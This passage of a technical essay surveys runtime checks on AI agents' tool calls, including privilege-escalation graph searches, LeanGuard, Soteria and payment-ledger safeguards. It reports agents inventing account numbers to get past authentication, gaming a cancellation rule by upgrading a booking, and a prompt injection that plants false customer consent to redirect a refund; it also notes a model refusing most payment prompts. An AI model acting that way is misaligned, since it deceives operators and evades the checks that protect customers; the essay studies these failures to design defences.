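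For a check on proposed changes, let an edge from u to v mean that u can take on v's rights or alter them. Let R(G) be the set of principals in graph G from which at least one administrator node is reachable, including the administrators themselves. If G is the present graph and G′ is the graph after the change, the change creates a new path to administrator rights when R(G′) contains a principal that R(G) doesn't. The comparative invariant is

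R(G′) ⊆ R(G).

The check can compute R(G′) by searching backwards from the administrators:

1. Mark every administrator node in G′ and put it in a queue.
2. Take a node v from the queue. For each edge from some u to v, mark u if it isn't marked yet, record v as its next step, and put u in the queue.
3. Repeat until the queue is empty. The marked nodes are R(G′).
4. Refuse the change if any marked node is missing from R(G), which the check has stored from last time.

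The recorded next steps form a path that the refusal message can show. The search handles each node and each edge at most once, so its running time is proportional to their total number, O(|V| + |E|). Searching forwards from every principal would repeat much of the same work.

Suppose the hospital has five roles. Nightly runs scheduled jobs, WebAgent belongs to the website agent, Uploader puts brochures online, Deploy updates the servers, and Admin can do anything. The present edges are:

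```text
Nightly  → WebAgent
WebAgent → Uploader
Deploy   → Admin
```

Here R(G) is {Admin, Deploy}. The agent now proposes to let Uploader take on Deploy, so that new brochures can go live without help from staff. The search marks Admin first, then Deploy, Uploader, WebAgent and Nightly:

| Role | Path to Admin before | Path to Admin after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deploy | Deploy → Admin | Deploy → Admin |
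| Uploader | None | Uploader → Deploy → Admin |
| WebAgent | None | WebAgent → Uploader → Deploy → Admin |
| Nightly | None | Nightly → WebAgent → Uploader → Deploy → Admin |

The check refuses the change because three roles would gain a path to administrator rights. Neither WebAgent nor Admin appears in the proposed edit, yet it would give the agent a way to take full control of the account. An edge from Uploader to Nightly would pass the check, because Nightly leads only back to WebAgent and Uploader. A blanket ban on letting one role take on another would block both edits.

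If a change only adds one edge from u to v, the check doesn't need a search. The edge creates a new path exactly when v is in R(G) and u isn't. A change that turns an ordinary role into an administrator requires the full search, because everyone who could already reach that role gains a path.

The definition needs adjusting in practice. A newly created role is never in R(G), so the check blocks any change that creates an administrator, and the hospital needs a way to approve one. The check also misses a second path to Admin for a principal that already has one. If staff later close the first path, the principal can still reach Admin through the second. Administrators also may not be the only targets worth protecting. Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing pathfinding.cloud* points out that a path between two ordinary principals matters if only one of them can read sensitive data. The hospital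 could run the same search backwards from every role that can read scans.

### Administrators that don't exist yet

The backward search starts from existing administrators, so it can miss a principal that is able to create a new one. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Cloud Resource Protection via Automated Security Property Reasoning*, describe three AWS roles. R1 can take on R2, R2 can take on R3, and R3 can attach new permissions to R1. None of the three is an administrator, so the search has no administrator to start from. But whoever controls R1 can take on R2, then R3, and use R3 to make R1 an administrator.

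SpecterOps' *An AWS Administrator Identity Crisis* (2024) separates principals that are administrators now from those that can become administrators by changing the environment. A check can find the second group by treating "take on" and "alter" as separate kinds of edge. If w can alter the rights of x, then any principal that can take on both w and x, directly or through others, can become an administrator. Every principal counts as able to take on itself. In the example, w is R3 and x is R1. R1 and R2 can both take on R3, but only R1 can take on R1, so R1 is the hidden administrator. The check runs two more backward searches for each "alter" edge, then adds the principals it finds to the starting queue.

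### What the edge list must contain

The guarantee covers only paths made of the types of edges that the check includes in its graph. If the graph includes edges for a role taking on another role, but not for a role replacing the code of a program that runs under another role, the check will approve changes that complete a path through such a program. The search will still finish normally and report no new path.

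The list therefore needs more than one kind of edge, and the graph needs resources as well as principals. SpecterOps' tool includes programs, servers, storage buckets and encryption keys as nodes, because a path can pass through them. It has 156 kinds of edge, but its path search follows only 36. The others record facts that aren't enough on their own to let an attacker move from one node to another. For instance, a role's policy may name a principal as trusted to take on the role, but the principal also needs its own permission to do so. Both conditions must hold before the tool adds an edge that the path search follows.

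Some edges depend on several permissions. A principal that can create roles, give them permissions and assume those roles can make itself an administrator, though each ability may be harmless alone. SpecterOps' tool combines these permissions into a single edge to the whole account. A plain graph search can still miss a combination split across two roles if an attacker could assume both. To find it, the check has to keep a set of everything the attacker controls and test each combination against the whole set.

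SpecterOps also lists what the tool leaves out. The tool doesn't collect permission assignments from AWS's single sign-on service or model network rules. It doesn't draw an edge when an encryption key's policy names a principal in another account. When it scans a whole organisation, it skips accounts it can't enter. It can find who may read a stored setting, but it never retrieves the value, so it can't determine whether the value is an administrator's password.

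The list also goes out of date. Datadog Security Labs describes a catalogue of known ways to gain rights on AWS that grew from 21 entries to 31. The added methods presumably worked before anyone listed them.

Drawing too many edges causes false blocks at worst when the rule is absolute, such as "Uploader can't reach Admin". But with a comparative invariant, an extra edge in the present graph can hide a new path by making it look as if the path already exists.

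Conditions are a likely cause of missed paths. Nobody can know in advance whether a future request will come from a certain internet address or use two-factor authentication, so SpecterOps' tool keeps any permission it can't rule out and ignores any denial it can't confirm. Suppose Uploader may already take on Deploy, but only from an address that it never uses. The tool still draws an edge from Uploader to Deploy. If an agent then deletes the condition, the graph stays the same, and the check reports no new path even though the path has just become usable.

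The check can avoid this by including uncertain edges in the resulting graph but leaving them out of the present one. It would then report every uncertain path as new, even when the proposed change is unrelated to it. An approved list of known paths would remove these false alarms, provided each entry records the condition that makes the path acceptable and lapses if that condition changes.

### Why there is no general algorithm

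Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no program can determine, for every permission system, whether a principal could ever obtain a certain right. Such a program would have removed the need for a hand-made list of edges.

In their model, the state is a table with a row for each subject (a user or running program) and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. A system also has a fixed list of commands. A command tests whether certain rights are present and, if so, adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. A command "leaks" a right if it puts the right into a cell that didn't contain it. The state is safe for that right if no sequence of commands starting from that state leaks it.

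Leaks in this sense are often harmless. For example, an owner who shares a file leaks the right to read it. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing trusted subjects from the table before checking for leaks, to see whether the remaining subjects could spread the right among themselves.

The proof uses a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Each subject represents one cell of the tape, and a right called "own" links it to the next. Other rights represent the symbol in the cell and the machine's current condition. Each command carries out one machine move, and if the machine moves past the last cell that has a subject, a command creates another subject. The system leaks a particular right exactly when the machine reaches its final condition. No algorithm can determine for every Turing machine whether this will happen, so none can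 determine whether an arbitrary permission system is safe.

In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li corrected two errors elsewhere in the 1976 paper, but the main result stands. They also proved that result for the question of whether one named subject can obtain a right over one named object, which is closer to the hospital's question.

The result applies to permission systems in general, but safety can be much easier to decide for particular systems. According to O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in the same year whose safety can be decided in time proportional to its size. Harrison and colleagues proved that the question is decidable for any system whose commands can't create subjects or objects, though deciding it can still take an impractically long time. According to Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman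 Model*, the problem remains undecidable if deletion is banned instead.

If a system can neither create subjects and objects nor delete anything, a program can check for new access by applying commands until no new rights appear. It must eventually stop, because the table has a fixed number of cells and each cell can gain each right only once. The graph search is a special case of this method, since it has a fixed set of nodes and marking one node never removes a mark from another.

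However, a fixed graph can miss attacks that create or delete things. *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking* (Shevrin and Margalit, 2023) describes a department's administrator role that may manage any role whose name begins with the department's prefix, except itself. It can't change its own rights, but it can create another role, give that role wide permissions and take it on. The new role can then delete the policy that protects a classified bucket. The attack passes through a role that isn't in the present graph, and its last step depends on deleting that policy.

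A combined edge like the one in SpecterOps' tool covers the creation of the role because an engineer anticipated it. Shevrin and Margalit instead use a model checker, a program that explores the sequences of changes an attacker could make. It also finds attacks in which someone gives up some rights to gain others later. The question is decidable because their model is finite. The program found attacks of up to five steps among hundreds of resources in under a minute. Like a tool with an incomplete edge list, it can't find an attack that uses an action missing from its model.

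A resulting-state check also solves an easier problem than the one Harrison and colleagues posed, because it can test each permission change when someone proposes it instead of considering every possible sequence of future changes. The graph is still necessary because taking on a role doesn't change any policy and may never reach the check. An attacker with stolen credentials may also be able to bypass the check when editing permissions.

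### Testing every change in time

The graph search is quick, but drawing the edges may be slow. With 1,000 principals there are 999,000 ordered pairs. At 182 milliseconds per query, running one query for each pair in sequence would take about 50 hours. An edit to one role affects at most the 1,998 pairs that include it, which would take about six minutes to check in sequence and much less in parallel, but an organisation-wide policy could affect every pair.

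Xu and colleagues describe Security Invariants, Amazon's system for testing security properties across resources. It rebuilds the graph from a snapshot. A scanner records the resources in a set of accounts, Zelkova determines which access edges exist, and a separate program tests the security properties as queries on the graph. One property requires every storage bucket to keep an access log. The query must exempt buckets that store other buckets' logs, since otherwise each log would need its own log.

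The system can analyse more than 600 million resources in 24 hours, but individual scans are slow. Among twelve sampled reviews, one with 1,400 resources took about five minutes and one with 457,370 took more than 12 hours. These times are acceptable for the system's purpose of reviewing services before they launch. The system scans resources that already exist, so it doesn't test proposed changes.

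AWS's engineers marked 7.0% of the findings as not useful: 5.2% described problems that another safeguard already dealt with, 1.7% concerned test resources, and 0.1% were wrong. If a check blocked changes based on such findings, nearly all of the 7.0% would be false blocks, even where the analysis was correct. These figures don't measure how many real problems the system missed.

Computer networks provide an older example of testing each change before it takes effect. In a software-defined network, a central program called the controller sends switches the rules they use to direct traffic. *VeriFlow* (Khurshid, Zou and colleagues, 2013) places a checker between the controller and the switches. The checker intercepts each new, changed or deleted rule and tests network-wide invariants, such as "no traffic travels in a loop" or "these packets always pass through the firewall". If a rule would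 break an invariant, VeriFlow can drop it, or install it and raise an alarm.

VeriFlow is fast because it examines only the traffic that a rule could affect. It divides this traffic into groups of packets that every switch treats alike. Suppose a switch has one rule for addresses beginning with 11.1 and another for those beginning with 12.1, and the controller adds a rule for all addresses beginning with 11. The new rule can't affect the 12.1 traffic, so VeriFlow considers only the addresses beginning with 11. It divides them into those below the 11.1 range, those within it and those above it. For each group, it builds a graph of how packets would move from switch to switch and tests the invariants on that graph.

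Khurshid and colleagues simulated a network of 172 routers and replayed 90,000 real routing updates. VeriFlow checked an update in 0.38 milliseconds on average, and 97.8% of checks took less than one millisecond. Testing the invariants took only 0.01 milliseconds of that average. 94.5% of updates affected only one group of packets. The slowest check took 159.2 milliseconds, for an update that affected 511 groups.

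Broken links were much harder to check, because most affected more than 1,000 groups. VeriFlow took 1.15 seconds on average to work out the consequences of a broken link, and 4.05 seconds at most. It can't stop a link from failing, so it can only raise an alarm. *Real time Network Policy Checking Using Header Space Analysis*, by Kazemian, Chang and colleagues, describes another real-time checker, NetPlumber, which also uses the controller's central view to test proposed changes.

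An access checker could save time in the same way by redrawing only the edges that a change might affect. It wouldn't have to be as fast as VeriFlow, since people rarely mind waiting a few seconds for a permission change. When a rule affects too much traffic to check quickly, VeriFlow may install it first and remove it later if it breaks an invariant. Applying a change before checking it would be a poor choice for the hospital's scans, because an outsider could download them before the check finished.

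VeriFlow can also raise false alarms partway through a task. The controller may need to install rules on several switches to create one route, and packets on that route can be lost until the last rule is in place. Khurshid and colleagues suggest that the controller signal to VeriFlow when a set of rules is complete. They also assume that VeriFlow has a complete view of the network and leave networks with several controllers as an open problem.

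## Placing the check between an agent and its tools

VeriFlow can stop a bad rule because every rule passes through it on the way from the controller to the switches. A check on an AI agent needs the same position between the language model and its tools. To use a tool, the model outputs a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and its arguments. An ordinary program, the host, then carries out the request. The check belongs in the host, just before it runs the tool.

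Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, describe a check of this kind for agents that serve customers. Adapted to the hospital, their sequence would look roughly like this:

1. The agent proposes to copy scan-17 into exports/.
2. The host holds the call and treats everything in it as untrusted data.
3. The host reads the facts that the rules need from the systems that hold them. The scan's label comes from the inventory, and the bucket's access policy comes from the cloud provider.
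4. The check evaluates the rules on those facts, computing the resulting state if the rules require it.
5. If the rules pass, the host records that the call is about to run, then runs it with credentials that the agent doesn't have.
6. The host records the outcome as success, failure or unknown, and passes the tool's answer to the agent.

If a rule fails in step 4, the host runs nothing and returns a reason, for example:

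```json
{
  "decision": "deny",
  "rule": "no anonymous request can read a sensitive file",
  "evidence": "anyone may read exports/*; scan-17 is labelled sensitive",
  "hint": "choose a private folder"
}
```

The host writes the record in step 5 before making the call because the connection might fail partway through. If that happened during a payment, nobody would know for a while whether the money had left. LeanGuard counts a single-use operation as used as soon as the host sends it, so the agent can't repeat it while the outcome is unknown.

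### Evidence the agent can't supply

An agent's statement that "the customer has agreed" is only text from a language model, which may be repeating something an attacker planted. In an example from Sankar and colleagues, a shop's agent handling an exchange reads a tool output containing a false statement that the customer has already approved the exchange. The output also contains an instruction to put the price difference on the attacker's gift card. LeanGuard blocks the call because the card isn't on the customer's account and there is no trusted record of a confirmation.

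Agents also make up evidence without an attacker's help. Dantas and colleagues report that in the study where a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, agents that couldn't take the legitimate route invented account numbers and policy codes to get past authentication. When the safeguard blocked those, they invented others. A rule that checks only an account number's format would accept some of the invented numbers, so the host has to look the number up.

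Consent is harder to look up. LeanGuard requires a confirmation record that is tied to the exact action, its arguments, the state at the time and the details shown to the customer, and that works only once. Approval for a $20 refund therefore doesn't cover a $200 refund or a second $20 refund. The proofs behind LeanGuard don't cover the step of turning a conversation into such a record. In the experiments, a separate model call stood in for the confirmation screen, and some of its records were wrong, including one that left out the customer's limit on the payment.

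*Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (Yin, 2026) describes an agent that moves money on public ledgers, the shared records behind cryptocurrencies, where nobody can reverse a final payment. Its payment tool reads the balance directly from the ledger before signing, because a cached copy may be out of date. The tool first returns a preview and pays only if a second call sets "confirm" to true. For a time, some software sent the value "false" as text. The programming language Python treats any non-empty text as true, so although the rule was correct, the code that read its input accepted unconfirmed calls as confirmed.

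### Closing the other routes

Sankar and colleagues say their guarantee assumes that the host reports the facts faithfully and that every consequential call goes through the check. Instructing the agent to use the official tools doesn't ensure the second. An agent with a terminal on a machine that stores the bucket's password can copy the scans with one command, without calling the copy tool. The hospital should therefore keep its passwords in the host. In Yin's system, agents that run on a schedule hold no signing keys. They use the same interface as people, with a token that lists the operations they may request. One program tests this token before any tool runs, because engineers might forget a tool if they had to add the test to each one.

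Consequential actions include some reads. For example, a request to open an outside web page can disclose a patient's name if the name is in the page's address.

General-purpose tools are a problem even when they go through the host. LeanGuard can't work out what an arbitrary shell command will do, so it refuses it. In a test described below, it refused 5,792 calls because it couldn't determine their effect, including 2,728 shell commands. Some of these were presumably harmless, and running commands in a copy of the system first could avoid some false blocks.

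The agent also must not be able to edit the rules. Suppose the hospital keeps its Rego rule in a repository that the agent maintains. The agent could delete the rule in one step and copy the scans in the next, and both steps would pass. The same applies to anything else that affects the verdict, including the check's code and settings.

With LeanGuard, the agent never writes rules, proofs or approval records. One of its policies also blocks eight operations regardless of the agent's permissions, including disabling security controls, erasing audit logs and escalating privileges. A language model can still help write the rules beforehand. Sankar and colleagues corrected a model's draft by hand and kept the rules fixed during the experiment.

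### One call, a batch or a whole plan

If the check runs on every call, every intermediate state must satisfy the invariant, which can make legitimate work impossible. Suppose the hospital has a second rule that the website's list of brochures must match the files in exports/. Adding a brochure takes two calls, one to upload the file and one to update the list. Whichever call comes first would make the list and the folder differ, so the check rejects it and the agent can never add a brochure.

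Databases solve the same problem with transactions. A transaction groups several changes, and the database can wait until the end of the group to check some constraints. If the final state satisfies them, all the changes take effect together, and otherwise none does. Under the usual settings, other users can't see the unfinished changes, so they don't act on the temporary mismatch.

When an agent makes a series of tool calls, checking every call requires the state after each one to satisfy the rules, while deferring the check to the end requires only the final state to satisfy them.

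Deferring the check is risky when outsiders can see intermediate states. If the agent makes a folder of scans public and then private again two calls later, the final state satisfies the invariant, but an outsider may already have downloaded the scans. A batch can also stop halfway. Yin points out that an interrupted plan can leave money in a state nobody asked for, such as when the agent has exchanged one currency for another but hasn't yet moved the proceeds to the intended ledger. The agent can't always undo the completed steps.

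A practical solution is to divide the rules into those that must hold at every moment, H, and those that may wait until the end of a batch, D:

H(s₁) ∧ … ∧ H(sₙ) ∧ D(sₙ).

The ban on publicly readable scans belongs in H, and the matching list of brochures belongs in D. A rule that code must compile also belongs in D, which suits the reorganisation of code that Barke and Murali discuss. The person who writes a rule should decide where it belongs, because an agent that could defer the ban on public scans could get around it. The host also needs a time limit for batches, or an agent could leave a batch open and never face the final test.

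Other rules require the agent to do something later, such as "after writing a file, read it back to confirm the contents". The agent breaks this rule by omitting the later call, so no single call violates it. A check on individual calls can block a call but can't make the agent issue one. It also can't warn the agent that a permitted call will leave it unable to finish the task. For example, an agent might cancel a customer's flight and only then learn that a rule forbids the replacement booking. Dantas and colleagues argue for rules on whole plans because a monitor that tests one action can't evaluate actions the model hasn't generated yet.

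### Soteria: a verified plan and a monitor

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that verifies a plan before the agent calls any tool. Its rules apply to the record of tool calls, whereas the hospital's invariant applies to the state of the bucket. If the state includes that record, a rule on past calls becomes a rule on the state, as with the budget rule earlier.

The language model writes its plan in a small programming language. Tool calls lead from each stage of the plan to others, and each branch has a condition for taking it. Every tool has a contract, with a condition on its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. The guarantees take the place of T because the verifier can assume them after each call. Dafny, a program verifier that relies on an SMT solver, then checks every path through the plan.

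Take an airline agent that has to cancel a reservation. One rule requires the agent to confirm first that the passenger hasn't already flown any part of the trip:

```text
for every call c to Cancel,
there is a call d to NoFlown such that
    d comes before c,
    d and c name the same reservation, and
    d returned "true"
```

The model's plan looks up the reservation, calculates the hours since booking, cancels if the result is 24 or less, and otherwise stops. Dafny finds a path that reaches Cancel without a call to NoFlown. Soteria rejects the plan and reports the failed rule to the model, which can try again up to eight times.

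Soteria also verifies that the plan can't get stuck. The conditions "24 hours or less" and "more than 24" cover every case. If the model had written "less than 24" and "more than 24", a booking made exactly 24 hours ago would have no next step. Other rules restrict where a value can come from. For example, a refund amount must derive from an earlier lookup of the reservation, so the model can't make one up.

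Long plans are hard to get right, so Soteria keeps a library of verified sub-plans for routine procedures such as cancellations and refunds. The model can use a sub-plan as if it were a single tool. With the library, GPT-5.4-mini produced a verified plan in 65 of 68 planning rounds, compared with 38 of 60 without it.

A verified plan doesn't guarantee safe behavior, because the agent may depart from it. Soteria also continues with a partly verified plan if the model runs out of attempts. It therefore has a second check, a monitor that refuses any proposed call that would make the record break a rule. After a refusal, the agent sees the remaining steps of the plan, which may help it find a permitted way to finish.

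He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks: 50 for an airline, 114 for a shop and 43 involving files and documents. No run with Soteria broke any of the written rules. The next table shows the share of tasks that agents with Soteria completed without breaking a rule, alongside the best result from an unguarded agent or one of three other safeguards.

| Model | Airline: best other / Soteria | Shop: best other / Soteria | Files: best other / Soteria |
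| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% / 60.0% | 20.2% / 35.1% | 2.3% / 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% / 62.0% | 38.6% / 45.6% | 2.3% / 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% / 70.0% | 31.6% / 56.1% | 4.7% / 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% / 88.0% | 46.5% / 90.4% | 11.6% / 18.6% |

To find out which part of the system was responsible, He and colleagues added the parts one at a time on the airline tasks:

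| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unverified plan | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| Verified plan | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| Verified plan with sub-plans | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| The same with the monitor | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

Verifying the plan removed only a few violations, and the monitor removed the rest. So the guarantee comes from checking each call, much as in LeanGuard. The verified plan is probably useful mainly because it helps the agent finish, but the experiment doesn't show how much it helps, because He and colleagues didn't test the monitor without a verified plan.

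Some of the gains may also be smaller than they look, because the main results come from one run per task. In a repeat with five runs on the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 50.8% of the time with Soteria and 48.0% with AgentSpec, an existing monitor that tests rules before each call. The confidence intervals overlap. The repeat allowed three planning retries instead of eight, which may explain part of the difference from the main result.

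"No violations" means no violations of the 98 rules that He and colleagues wrote, and they corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results. Writing the rules took a few hours for each set of tasks. Strict rules also lowered the completion rate on the file tasks. Opus completed 30.2% of them with no safeguard and 18.6% with Soteria, whether or not it broke rules along the way. Many of the violations were failures to read a file before or after writing it, so an operator who cares less about those reads might prefer the unguarded agent.

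Soteria makes a new plan at each turn of a conversation, so the airline and shop tasks cost roughly two to seven times as much as with an unguarded agent. The file tasks needed only one plan each and cost less than with an unguarded agent.

One unguarded run shows how an agent can satisfy a condition by changing the facts. The airline allows customers to cancel business-class bookings. An agent upgraded a reservation to business class and then cancelled it, and the benchmark gave it full marks. Soteria would have stopped this run because the agent never called NoFlown. But Soteria's eligibility rule seems to accept any earlier lookup that shows a business-class cabin, so an agent that called NoFlown and looked up the upgraded reservation might get through. This is the same trick as removing the label from a scan, and it has the same remedy. The rule should refer to the cabin class recorded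 before the agent changed it.

### LeanGuard: conditions on the present state and history

LeanGuard gets its name from Lean 4, a language for writing both programs and mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Its policies contain permits, which put a call in an allowed class, requirements, which must hold whenever they apply, and prohibitions. With permits p, requirements r and prohibitions f, LeanGuard allows a call exactly when

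(p₁ ∨ p₂ ∨ …) ∧ (r₁ ∧ r₂ ∧ …) ∧ ¬(f₁ ∨ f₂ ∨ …) ∧ (no rule ran into an error).

The last condition matters when a fact is missing. Suppose a rule requires that a bill is "not overdue", and the bill has no due date. A carelessly written program might evaluate "overdue" as false, so that the rule passes. LeanGuard treats the missing date as an error and refuses the call. The hospital's first Rego rule accidentally did the opposite, since an unknown policy produced no message.

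Rules can refer to history in three ways: something held at the previous relevant event, something happened at least once, or something has held ever since a certain event. They can limit these conditions to one customer or order, for example by requiring that the agent looked up an order before changing it.

LeanGuard tests conditions on the present state and the history rather than computing the resulting state, so its rules are preconditions in Dijkstra's sense. They allow and reject the same changes as a resulting-state check if they match the weakest precondition of the invariant. In an example from Sankar and colleagues, an account has spent 60 units of a budget of 100. The weakest precondition is "spent + amount ≤ 100", so the check rejects a request to spend 70 more but would allow 40.

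Most of LeanGuard's rules have no written invariant from which to derive the precondition. Sankar and colleagues prove that the program allows a call only if the call satisfies the logical meaning of the rules. The proof excludes errors in how the program evaluates the rules, but rules could still be missing or too weak.

The first test used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents help simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a telephone company. The policy was 583 lines long and had 45 rules for the agent's 43 tools. In the shop, for instance, the customer had to own the order and confirm any change, and the agent could cancel an order only while it was pending. Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 tasks under three conditions, for 1,390 runs per condition.

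| | No check | Bare refusal | Refusal with feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forbidden calls executed | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Calls stopped | – | 983 | 719 |
| Refused actions later done properly | – | 5.5% | 9.1% |

The zeros follow from the design, since LeanGuard never runs a call that its rules forbid. The 33 calls without LeanGuard are a minimum, because Sankar and colleagues found them by replaying recorded runs, which can't show whether a customer would have confirmed a change.

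Those 33 calls occurred in 28 of the 1,390 runs. With bare refusals, agents completed about 53 fewer tasks than with no check. With feedback, they completed about 25 fewer, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.21). An operator would accept that loss if the forbidden calls were irreversible payments, but perhaps not if staff could easily correct them.

The loss with feedback came entirely from the shop, where success fell from 73.9% to 66.0%. Success rose slightly for the airline and the telephone company. False blocks may explain part of the shop's drop. One of its rules allows only one modification per order, which is stricter than the shop's actual policy, and that rule stopped 158 calls across the two guarded conditions.

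Feedback includes the rule that failed and a hint such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange". It made agents less likely to repeat the same call and more likely to meet the missing requirement and try again. Even so, more than 90% of refused actions never went through in a permitted form. Many had no permitted form, for example because the policy ruled them out entirely.

Sankar and colleagues also had LeanGuard search for corrections to refused calls. Of 1,613 refusals, 252 were due to argument values. For 88 of these, LeanGuard found an alternative and proved it acceptable, typically in 2 milliseconds. Most of the alternatives sent a refund to the customer's original payment method. The search ran only on recorded refusals, so it's unclear how much it would help an agent during a live task.

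A second language model, acting as a judge, flagged possible policy violations in 9.7% of runs without a check and 6.5% of runs with feedback. Some of the remaining flags were mistaken, but others concerned requirements that no rule covered, such as not passing a customer to a human agent too early.

### The cost of a read-only deployment

The second test used DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents. A direct attack gives the agent harmful instructions in the request itself, while an indirect attack hides them in material the agent reads. LeanGuard required a specific permission for every effect of a tool call. Sankar and colleagues gave the agents permission to read public data and the customer's own records, but not to write anything.

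| | No check | LeanGuard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

The agents failed 1,918 ordinary tasks with LeanGuard that they completed without it. In 992 of these, LeanGuard first refused to let the agent register a patient, and the agent couldn't continue without doing so. In another 810, LeanGuard first refused some other write that the agent had no permission or approval for, such as a booking, a trade or an email. Only 103 failures began with a missing fact, a malformed call or an effect that LeanGuard couldn't determine. In the other 13, LeanGuard never intervened.

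So the missing permissions caused nearly all of the drop in completed ordinary tasks, but they also provided much of the protection. In travel, finance and law, no direct attacks or ordinary tasks succeeded with LeanGuard. An action-level rule that banned all writes would probably have done about as well there. For the telephone company, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, while the rate for ordinary tasks stayed at about 75%. This is more encouraging, although those ordinary tasks rarely needed a write.

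The test therefore doesn't show how well the rules would separate harmful writes from useful ones when an attacker tries to make harmful writes look useful. The customer service test included useful writes but no attackers. A better test would attack agents that have the permissions their ordinary tasks require.

In the 289 attacks that still succeeded, LeanGuard allowed no tool call that changed anything. The harm was in the agent's reply, which a check on tool calls doesn't examine. Examples include a false bill amount and a manipulated diagnosis.

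### Payments on public ledgers

Yin's payment system also involves the user in the check. Its state records the balance for each wallet, ledger, address and type of asset. Before a payment, the tool shows the user which balances would change and by how much, so the user can compare this part of the resulting state with the original request.

The system follows seven rules, which Yin calls invariants, although most of them govern steps rather than states. They cover the preview, the balance test, the token, how to report uncertain outcomes, and when to retry. Yin proves that if the rules hold, and given assumptions such as correct code and uncompromised keys, a request either does nothing or makes exactly the payment in the preview, once.

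In April 2026, an agent that exchanged 200 units of a dollar-linked currency each day got a "failed" response and tried again. Both payments had gone through, so it exchanged 400 units. Because of that loss, the rule on retries now requires an agent to confirm that the first payment is not on the ledger before repeating it.

The proof doesn't cover whether the preview matches what the user meant. If the agent turns "send one unit" into a payment of ten, a person can notice the error in the preview. When the agent runs unattended, its token is the only remaining check, and a token that permits transfers would allow the payment of ten. Yin suggests adding spending caps and lists of approved destinations to the token, which seems necessary for any agent that pays without supervision.

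Yin tested the system with 60 prompts designed to cause such failures and compared it with a simple agent that had the same tools but no safeguards. These are the pass rates for the three models that completed the full comparison:

| Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 10.2% | 81.7% | 71.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.7-highspeed | 10.0% | 86.7% | 76.7 |
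| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 56.7% | 60.0% | about 3 |

The average gain on the first two models was about 74 points. Gemini gained little because it declined to use the payment tools on 46 of the 60 prompts even without safeguards. Yin concludes that a test on a single model can produce almost any figure for the value of a safeguard. This seems right, and it's also a reason to repeat the test whenever an operator changes the agent's model.

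The size of the gains is less certain than the contrast between the models. The runs without safeguards ended at the model's first response, so they measured what the model first tried to do and gave it no chance to reconsider. Refusals and requests for clarification counted as passes unless the payment should have succeeded, which favours a cautious system. The test also didn't measure how often the safeguards block legitimate payments, and Yin hasn't released the data.

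According to the system's own records, 28 of 87 runs of the scheduled exchange succeeded, 28 ended with the agent handing the decision to a person, 21 ended in an error and 10 in a safety stop. No run made a duplicate payment.

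## Keeping the verdict valid until the change takes effect

Every check described so far produces its verdict before the change takes effect. The gap may last a millisecond if the host runs the tool at once, or a day if someone has to approve the change first. Other agents and staff keep changing the system during that gap.

Suppose exports/ is empty and private, and an agent proposes to copy scan-17 into it. The copy passes the check, then waits an hour for a doctor's approval. During that hour, the website agent proposes to publish exports/. The folder still holds nothing sensitive, so this change also passes and takes effect immediately. When the doctor approves the copy, the host carries it out, and anyone can read the scan.

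Both verdicts were correct at the time. The check tested I(T(s₀, a)), where s₀ was the state it read, but the copy took effect in a later state, s₁. The induction requires I(T(s₁, a)) to be true. Peng (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, calls this failure stale authorization, or stale approval when the outdated decision came from a person.

But many changes during the wait are harmless. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that proposes an £80 refund under a limit of £100 and waits for approval. The refund is still justified if the customer's display name changes or the limit falls to £90, but not if the limit falls to £50 or another worker issues the refund first. The paper uses "version conflict" for any change to the data the agent read, and "decision conflict" for a version conflict that removes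 the justification for the action.

### Three guards at the moment of commit

A guard is a second test, run when the change is committed. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares three guards that differ only in what they test. The first blocks the action if anything in the system has changed since the agent read it. The second blocks the action only if the data the agent read has a new version number. The third ignores version numbers and checks the safety condition again.

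In one of their examples, an agent wants to promote a snapshot, a saved copy of a dataset, to live use. The agent has read that the snapshot passed validation, that nobody has promoted it yet, that policy allows the promotion, and that the record is at version 1. The guards respond differently to three possible changes:

| Change before the commit | Block on any change | Block if the data read has changed | Re-evaluate the condition |
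| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Validation now fails; version 2 | Block | Block | Block |
| An audit counter moves; version 2 | Block | Block | Allow |
| A separate note confirms that no earlier attempt took effect; still version 1 | Block | Allow | Allow |

Zheng and colleagues tested the guards in a simulator with 16 tasks, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file or granting a role. The simulator introduced outdated reads, delayed updates, partly completed operations, changes by others, and timeouts after an action had succeeded. Each kind of fault had a dangerous and a harmless version. Three small language models made 3,456 proposals, and the simulator replayed each one under every guard.

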